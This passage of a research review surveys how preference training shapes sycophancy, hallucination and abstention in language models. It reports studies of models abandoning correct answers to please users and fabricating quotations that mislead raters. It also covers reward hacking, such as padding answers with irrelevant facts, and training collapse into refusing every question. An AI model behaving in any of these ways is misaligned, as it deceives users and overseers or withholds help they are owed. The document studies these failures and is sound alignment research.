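Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by telling users what they already believe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98%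 of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer in the question, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

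In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also preferred the explained correction overall, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were hard to beat because the team had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples.

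Optimizing against such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though sycophancy was already present before that stage. Picking the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. A reward model can prefer truth on average and still leave a lot of sycophancy. For each misconception, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic and kept the one the reward model scored highest. About 75% of the selected answers to the hardest misconceptions still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose from the same samples.

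Later work narrows the claim that human preference data rewards sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore depends on the subject, the user and the instructions to raters. Models still show sycophancy, however. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a simple statement of opinion from the user led models from seven families to endorse a false belief 63.7% of the time on average.

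### How raters' habits become the model's habits

A reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices. Suppose raters notice a false statement in 30% of the pairs that contain one, and otherwise choose at random. They then prefer the right answer 65% of the time, a reward gap of 0.62 points in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that, between two equally accurate answers, they prefer the more confident one 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10 points. If the two effects add up, a confident wrong answer scores 0.48 points more than a hedged right one, and the reward model predicts that raters will choose it 62% of the time.

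Real reward models have a bias of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on four sets of questions. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the reward model ranked a right answer that expressed uncertainty above a plain wrong answer less than half the time. The rates across all 20 ran from 24% to 78%. The reward models were even worse at preferring a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, and one of them did so in only 0.7% of cases on a set of mathematics questions. That preference is the part of Schulman's ordering that should teach a model to express doubt, and these reward models usually reversed it. An intervention inside the reward models to cancel the bias raised the rates for hedged right answers to between 46% and 81%, so developers can correct part of the bias without new labels.

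Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias. A model can learn to sound confident in every answer, but it can answer correctly only where it has the information, so it can keep gaining reward from tone after it can gain no more from truth. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, describes a general pattern in which real quality improves at first and then gets worse as training raises the reward model's score.

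Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Developers sometimes penalise length because reward models favour long answers. Hedges make answers longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a length penalty removes them and leaves the model more dependent on stated confidence. The paper doesn't test this step directly, and its experiment covers only one dataset, one reward model and one trained model.

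Rewarding a confident tone does harm partly because tone is a poor guide to truth. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Hedging detected errors with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

People do respond to hedges, so accurate ones would be valuable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied people working with an AI partner that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers added hedges to all the incorrect turns and no others, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the hedges came from the system's own measure of uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance of both correct and incorrect turns then fell somewhat, but neither change was statistically significant.

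### Which errors raters catch

Raters are good at catching errors visible in the answer itself. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, they easily rejected arguments that began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. They also caught obvious errors of cause and effect, and lines of code that would plainly crash. The models typically made these errors before RLHF. After RLHF, their arguments for wrong answers were consistent and contained subtler fallacies.

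Having the source text helps raters, but less than the InstructGPT results suggest. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The rater had the passage but still agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, so a rater who looks up such a quotation will find it. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study also under-reported misstatements of the supplied text, especially when the tone was assertive.

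Specialist work is even harder to judge, because raters fall back on quick checks. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After RLHF, wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. On one problem, the program from the model trained with RLHF passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the rater's first test.

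Raters can't tell whether a claim about a rare fact is true just by reading it. A sentence that gives a stranger's birthday as 3 July looks the same whether it is true or false, and a plausible invented reference looks like a real one. Without looking the claim up, a rater can only go by style. Base models are also most likely to invent facts of this kind, so human preference is weakest as a signal on the questions for which Schulman wanted to use it.

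### Better-equipped raters

Developers can give raters more time, knowledge or help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better practice can solve from more fundamental ones. Carelessness and lack of time are in the first group. The second includes problems that arise because hard tasks are difficult to judge and people can be misled.

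Experts catch more errors than crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues found errors that their crowdworkers had missed, and they recommend trained and well-paid raters. Time also matters, since the answer key for Wen and colleagues' passages came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. But one of the two reward models for those passages was also trained on labels from people without a time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted by 24 percentage points, so careful labels don't guarantee a reward model that is hard to exploit. Experts are also expensive, and each knows only a few subjects.

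Letting raters search the web helps most with rare facts, because it gives them a source to check. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that searched the web and quoted pages to support its answers, so that raters could judge accuracy without doing all the research themselves. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those written by people 56% of the time. This figure again measures preference rather than accuracy, and a model that picks its own quotations can quote selectively. Raters who search independently are better protected against this, but they need more time for each answer.

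The third option is to have another model look for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to criticise code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the errors occurred naturally. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when a person worked with it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a passage that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without a debate.

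The debate result is encouraging because persuasion worked in favour of the truth. When one model argues for a false answer, the other has a reason to expose it, whereas the raters in Wen and colleagues' study heard only one side. But the debaters had not trained for long against the judges they were trying to convince. Wen and colleagues point out that few methods of AI assistance have been tested on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that preference training tends to leave behind.

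Wen and colleagues also trained their models with actual correctness as the reward. The models then became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. So reinforcement learning does not have to produce persuasive falsehoods if the reward comes from a reliable check of the answer.

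## Rewards for checked facts and for abstaining

Later methods keep the reinforcement learning used in RLHF, but they check responses against a reference answer or retrieved documents instead of predicting what a rater would prefer. They often set a separate reward for abstaining. Their success shows that reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, but it does not show that human preference is a good signal for doing so, because these methods override or remove that signal.

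### Correcting the preference pairs

The smallest change is to keep the preference pairs but correct those that favour a falsehood. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a rater may prefer a polished sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra", and DPO then makes the answer about Sydney more likely. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in a public collection of preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers when only the rejected one is factual.

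F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. For these pairs, F-DPO replaces $m$ with $m - 100$. Ordinary DPO has little further effect on a pair once $m$ is well above zero, while F-DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart for much longer.

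The researchers tested seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models, while F-DPO lowered the rate of six and raised that of Gemma-2-2B slightly, from 10% to 12%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 42% of answers to 30% with ordinary DPO and to 8% with F-DPO. Since GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, part of the gain may reflect quirks in its scoring. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has a fixed answer key, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 50% to 58.5%.

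### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without preference data. The model answers each training question several times, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each answer with a reference answer. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. By the expected-reward rule, the model does better to answer than to abstain when its chance of being right is above 50%.

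The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward only distinguishes right answers from everything else, both get −1, both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so the mean is −0.5 and the abstention becomes more likely. In a group with more right answers than wrong ones, the mean is above zero and abstaining becomes less likely.

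Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, and ran the experiment with and without the pages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages of all questions, in the order right / wrong / abstained.

| Training | With web pages | Without web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows "I don't know" | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 |
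| RLHF | 52.7 / 39.7 / 7.6 | 36.7 / 35.3 / 28.0 |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |

With the pages, TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and also produced more right ones, presumably because the model learned to use the pages better. In the second column the model has only its memory, which is closer to the question about a stranger's birthday. There, right answers fell by 1.4 points and wrong answers by 28 points. This is good evidence for Schulman's premise that the model carries information about what it knows, and that a suitable reward can teach it to act on that information. RLHF also reduced errors on these questions, but by far less.

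Training with fresh samples matters a lot. When Wei and colleagues turned the same kind of judgement into fixed pairs for DPO, the model with web pages still gave 43.7% wrong answers. Repeating DPO with new pairs lowered the error rate to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

The quality of the checker matters as much. With a simple rule-based checker in place of the language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. Such a checker can reject right answers because of their wording. If it rejects half of them, a right answer receives an average reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0$, the same as abstaining, and a wrong one still receives −1. The model can then never do better than abstain, however much it knows.

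### Long answers and the reward for saying less

A long answer such as a biography has no reference answer to compare it with, so checking programs split it into single claims, search for evidence on each, and count how many the evidence supports. The share of supported claims is called factual precision. A model can raise its factual precision by saying less, because an answer with a single claim, if correct, scores the same as one with fifty correct claims and no errors.

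Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also found a less obvious way for a model to raise its score, by giving correct facts that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in training replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but nearly useless to anyone who wanted to know about Wildes.

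Their reward therefore has three parts. If a checking program called VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and evidence for $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\log(1+F) + b\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This also reduces the advantage of very short answers, so a single correct claim scores 0.5, while nine correct claims out of nine score 0.9. The second part rewards detail, with weight $a$. The third part adds $b$ if a language model judges the answer better overall than one from the starting model. This is meant to catch answers like the one about Wildes.

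The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six benchmarks. For the last column, GPT-4o chose between the trained model's answer and the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
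| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding detail to keep models from saying less gave the highest precision and the most correct claims, but the worst answers, because the models padded them with true but irrelevant general facts. The comparison with the starting model did the most to prevent this padding, and the main version of the method sets the weight on detail to zero. The model trained with that version makes 23% more correct claims than the starting model and about half as many unsupported ones.

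DPO on pairs chosen for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already limited the difference in length between the two answers in each pair to about 10%, to keep the model from learning to favor short answers. All these figures come from automatic checkers. The researchers did no human evaluation, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer.

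### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which gives no partial credit.

1. From a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they select prompts whose answers contain facts that someone could check.
2. For each prompt, they run a web search based on the recorded answer and store up to ten pages.
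3. During training, the model writes several answers to the prompt. A search program picks the eight stored passages most relevant to each answer.
4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer together with the passages and looks for contradictions. If it finds none, the answer earns 1. A single contradiction anywhere in the answer reduces the reward to 0.

GRPO then trains the model on these rewards, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The researchers applied the method to Qwen3-8B and compared the results with those from other rewards. The table's first column of figures gives false claims as a share of all claims in long answers, and the next two give wrong answers as a share of all questions. PopQA consists of factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval measures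 how often a language model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a fixed competitor.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims, long answers | Wrong, PopQA | Wrong, GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO on factual precision | 53.4% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
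| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9% |

Chen, Asai and colleagues report 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA. These figures are drops in percentage points. The reductions relative to the original errors are 62% and 43%.

Most of the errors that training removed became abstentions. The trained model abstained on 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions, while right answers on PopQA fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the model answer every question, it was as accurate as before, so training had not erased its knowledge. On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model left out were false.

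Of the five rewards, the one for overall quality is closest to ordinary preference training, although a language model gave the ratings. Training with this reward increased the share of false claims in long answers. In one example, correcting a factual error raised an answer's quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Chen, Asai and colleagues give two reasons why graded scores did worse. One is that a model can raise a graded score without removing any errors. If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, adding ten true but trivial claims raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9. The binary reward stays at 0 until both errors are gone. Models trained on the graded score added irrelevant facts and vague statements that were hard to get wrong, which probably explains the fall on AlpacaEval from 54.7% to 42.2%.

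The other reason is that a graded score is noisy. It also varies with the style of an answer, how the program splits it into claims, and whether the search finds the right page, and a model can learn to exploit all of these. The reward was still sensitive to style when the researchers made VeriScore binary, with a pass mark of 50%. When they had Qwen3-32B rate whole answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, the trained model exploited Qwen's tendency to rate certain styles higher. The reward worked best when it was both binary and based on the whole answer. However, they describe their graded baseline as VeriScore alone, so the comparison may not show how Binary RAR would do against a graded reward with a relevance check like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used.

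Binary RAR gives "I don't know" a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, because it contradicts no document. By the expected-reward rule, the threshold for answering is then 100%, so the reward alone never favours risking a wrong answer. Longer answers are riskier. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with 10 independent claims passes 60% of the time, and one with 30 passes only 21% of the time. The penalty for drift keeps the model answering at length. In one test with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the coefficient prevented this.

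The verifier can also miss false claims about facts that appear in none of the stored pages. It checks for contradictions but does not require support, so an invented birthday passes if no passage gives the real one. The researchers expect such errors to be uncommon because they choose the pages to fit each prompt. The errors are most likely with obscure people.

### How a model can stop answering

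Another problem with rewards for abstaining is what Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the abstention trap. Suppose a model trained with TruthRL's rewards responds to a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.75, so the reward for abstaining is 0.75 above the mean and the reward for a wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.73 for abstaining and −0.58 for a wrong answer, so training makes abstaining more likely.

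In a group without a right answer, lowering the reward for abstaining does not weaken this push as long as the reward stays above that for a wrong answer. If the reward for abstaining were −0.9 instead of 0, it would be only 0.1 above the reward for a wrong answer, but the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, so the advantages would stay the same.

The model is meant to learn to abstain on questions beyond its knowledge. But a question that it gets right one time in five will also produce six wrong answers in a row about a quarter of the time. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from hard questions also affects easy ones. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, most groups that mixed abstentions with other answers contained no right answer, so the model was pushed towards abstaining before it had learned to answer better. In their least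 stable run, with 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on everything. All eight rewards in a group are then equal, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to set the reward according to the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one answer is right, the model evidently has some chance of answering correctly, so a right answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and an error earns −1. Wei and colleagues had tried a similar method, in which they sampled 256 answers per question before training and marked the questions the model never got right. It did not help, and they suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Gao and colleagues instead use the model's current answers to judge each question.

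This alone would not avoid the trap, because the new reward still favours abstaining when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. KARL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only these. The other half use the new reward, so that the model does not forget how to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

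The table shows Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google searches, without any supplied documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, first stage with the new reward only | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
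| KARL, first stage with the plain reward only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many wrong ones. The last two rows show that the mixture in the first stage matters. The model became too cautious without the plain reward. When trained on the plain reward alone in that stage, it stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward and the model never learned to abstain again.

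KARL gave 7.8 points more right answers than TruthRL's reward but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one. The extra errors may be partly due to KARL treating a question as answerable after a single lucky guess. If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a group of eight contains at least one right answer 57% of the time, and training then penalises abstaining.

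#### Why the drift penalty does not prevent collapse

The penalty for drift may fail to pull a model back when it starts refusing everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why mathematically. If the model attempts an answer with probability $p$, the reward and the penalty both change the log-odds of attempting by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. Both effects therefore weaken as the model gets closer to refusing everything, and the penalty no longer brings it back.

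Suppose a model can answer 40% of questions correctly, and it scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its average reward is −0.2 if it answers every question and 0 if it answers none. A developer watching the reward curve could easily miss that the model has stopped answering, because the curve rises as this happens.

In the setting that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the decision to answer must depend on a limited signal that all questions share, and abstaining must be a separate action that the model can choose during training. The first condition helps to explain why TruthRL avoided collapse when the model was given web pages, since the untrained model was right slightly more often than wrong. Without the pages, the untrained model was wrong more often than right, but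 it still answered 55% of questions after training, so meeting the first condition does not guarantee collapse.

GRPO also distorts the effect of the error penalty once answers have become rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 intends a threshold of 82%, but in such groups the training behaves as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%.

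Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They measured the probability that the model would attempt each of 500 easy questions it had not seen in training. Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs, although the model still got 94% to 97% of its answers right when forced to respond. The probability stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, so that signal had caused the model to abstain on easy questions. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters began abstaining just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

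They recommend taking the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$\alpha\, Y + 1 - (Y - q)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Whoever deploys the model then sets a threshold and withholds answers below it. The weight $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1, so it pays to become worse and admit it. With $\alpha = 2$, the same two models earn 1.39 and 1.

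With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The experiments were artificial in some respects. The researchers chose the mixture of questions to meet the first condition for collapse, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They also used a probe to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so they did not test confidence stated in words.

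### Tuning the reward for abstaining

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining while right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. The study used MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives right / wrong / abstained in percent, and its second column gives the threshold derived from the expected-reward rule.

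| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random choice among four options would score as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. IBM's Granite was right on less than half of its attempts before training, so at a reward of 0 or 0.3 it scored worse by answering everything than by abstaining, and it learned to abstain on all or almost all questions. Qwen was right on about 70% of its attempts, often enough that answering scored better at both rewards, and it kept answering. This fits the first condition of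 Che and colleagues, though the exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 100 questions.

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's rates of wrong and right answers both fell by 17 percentage points after training. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one, training left the score unchanged. If the penalty is three times the credit, the score per 100 questions rises from about −17 to +17.

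Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CRAG with web pages. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. The rule predicts these diminishing returns, since the second step moves the threshold from 50% to 75% and mostly affects answers that are more likely right than wrong. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but their measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions no credit. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score about 52 and the one trained with a reward of 0 about 49.

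A fixed reward sets the same threshold for abstaining on every question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of abstaining by the share of correct attempts in the group, which discourages abstaining on easy questions and encourages it on hard ones. In a single training run, the gain over TruthRL's reward was modest, with TIAR better at detecting when to abstain on 17 of 31 datasets.

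None of these settings can help a model that almost never abstains before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training, it was right on 66% of problems, wrong on 34% and never abstained. Jha and colleagues also tried first training the model to imitate examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". With this imitation stage and a lower reward for abstaining, the model ended at 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstained. Compared with the model that never abstained, its share of wrong answers was 8 points lower and its share of right answers was 31 points lower. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does almost four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

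## Whether reward training carries over to other tasks

TruthRL and KARL taught models to abstain on short factual questions, and most of the results above come from such questions, but chatbot users ask many other things. Reward training carries over if its benefit persists on tasks that the training did not include. A new task may cover a different topic, such as law instead of films, or require a page-long answer instead of a date. Its questions may have no answer, or may come up during a long conversation or a web search. A method can carry over to a new topic and still fail on long answers, so each kind of change needs its own test.

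### New topics and instructions

The most favourable evidence that reward training carries over comes from tests that change the topic or instructions. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with imitation alone, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. For summarisation, the models trained on Reddit posts and were then tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. Each model's score was the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to one written by a person. The RLHF model scored higher than the imitation-only model on both kinds of text.

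However, both models' scores fell by about the same amount when the models moved to news. The RLHF model started with a higher score and kept its lead, but RLHF did not reduce the effect of the change. In a second experiment, which used general instructions, the two scores again fell about equally on a collection of requests from other sources. The RLHF model's score fell much less than the other model's only on the hardest test, where each request contained several steps that often built on one another.

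The reward model also carried over well from Reddit summaries to news summaries. It predicted the human choice in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, and people agree with one another less about the news summaries.

These scores measure preference, not factual accuracy. If a reward model favours confident answers, that bias may carry over to new topics as easily as its good judgements do.

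*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a mathematical argument that RLHF should generalise. It proves a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the training data cover those features. A new topic can break the second assumption. The bound applies to the model's reward score, so it does not guarantee true answers if the reward does not penalise some errors.

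### Questions that have no answer

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make it worse at noticing that a question has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied this with mathematics in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of about 40,000 competition problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the edited problems and judged 87% to be unanswerable.

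In one problem, somebody writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The edited version omits the condition that the list starts at 1, so 21, 37 and 40 are also possible answers. After ordinary reward training, a model answered 37, based on the unsupported assumption that there were 18 numbers.

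Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Ordinary training used only answerable problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It cut refusal rates on unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases, but these are relative falls from low starting rates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

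The fix was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC 23 contains 40 answerable competition problems.

| Model | Refused, unanswerable maths | Refused, SelfAware | Right, AMC 23 |
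|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models also learned to refuse factual questions, even though the unanswerable training problems were all mathematical. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy on the other four answerable tests mostly fell by 5 points or less.

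The refusal rates are weaker evidence than they appear for Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. All the tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware and lose no points on the other tests. In the blackboard example, the retrained model abstained on the grounds that infinitely many combinations would fit, when there are only four.

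The reward itself also teaches something narrower. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability $u$, and that it would solve the problem with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Refusing earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so refusing is better when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

The threshold is 47% for a problem that the model would solve nine times out of ten, and 9% for one it would solve one time in ten. If the model is sure that the problem has an answer, $u$ is zero and refusing earns no reward, no matter how unlikely it is that the model will find the answer. This applies to a question about a stranger's birthday, which has an answer that the model does not know.

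*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and the same questions about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make something up about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, but not enough to make it reliable. Learning to reject nonsense may therefore do little to improve answers about the rare facts on which base models hallucinate most.

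### Reasoning models

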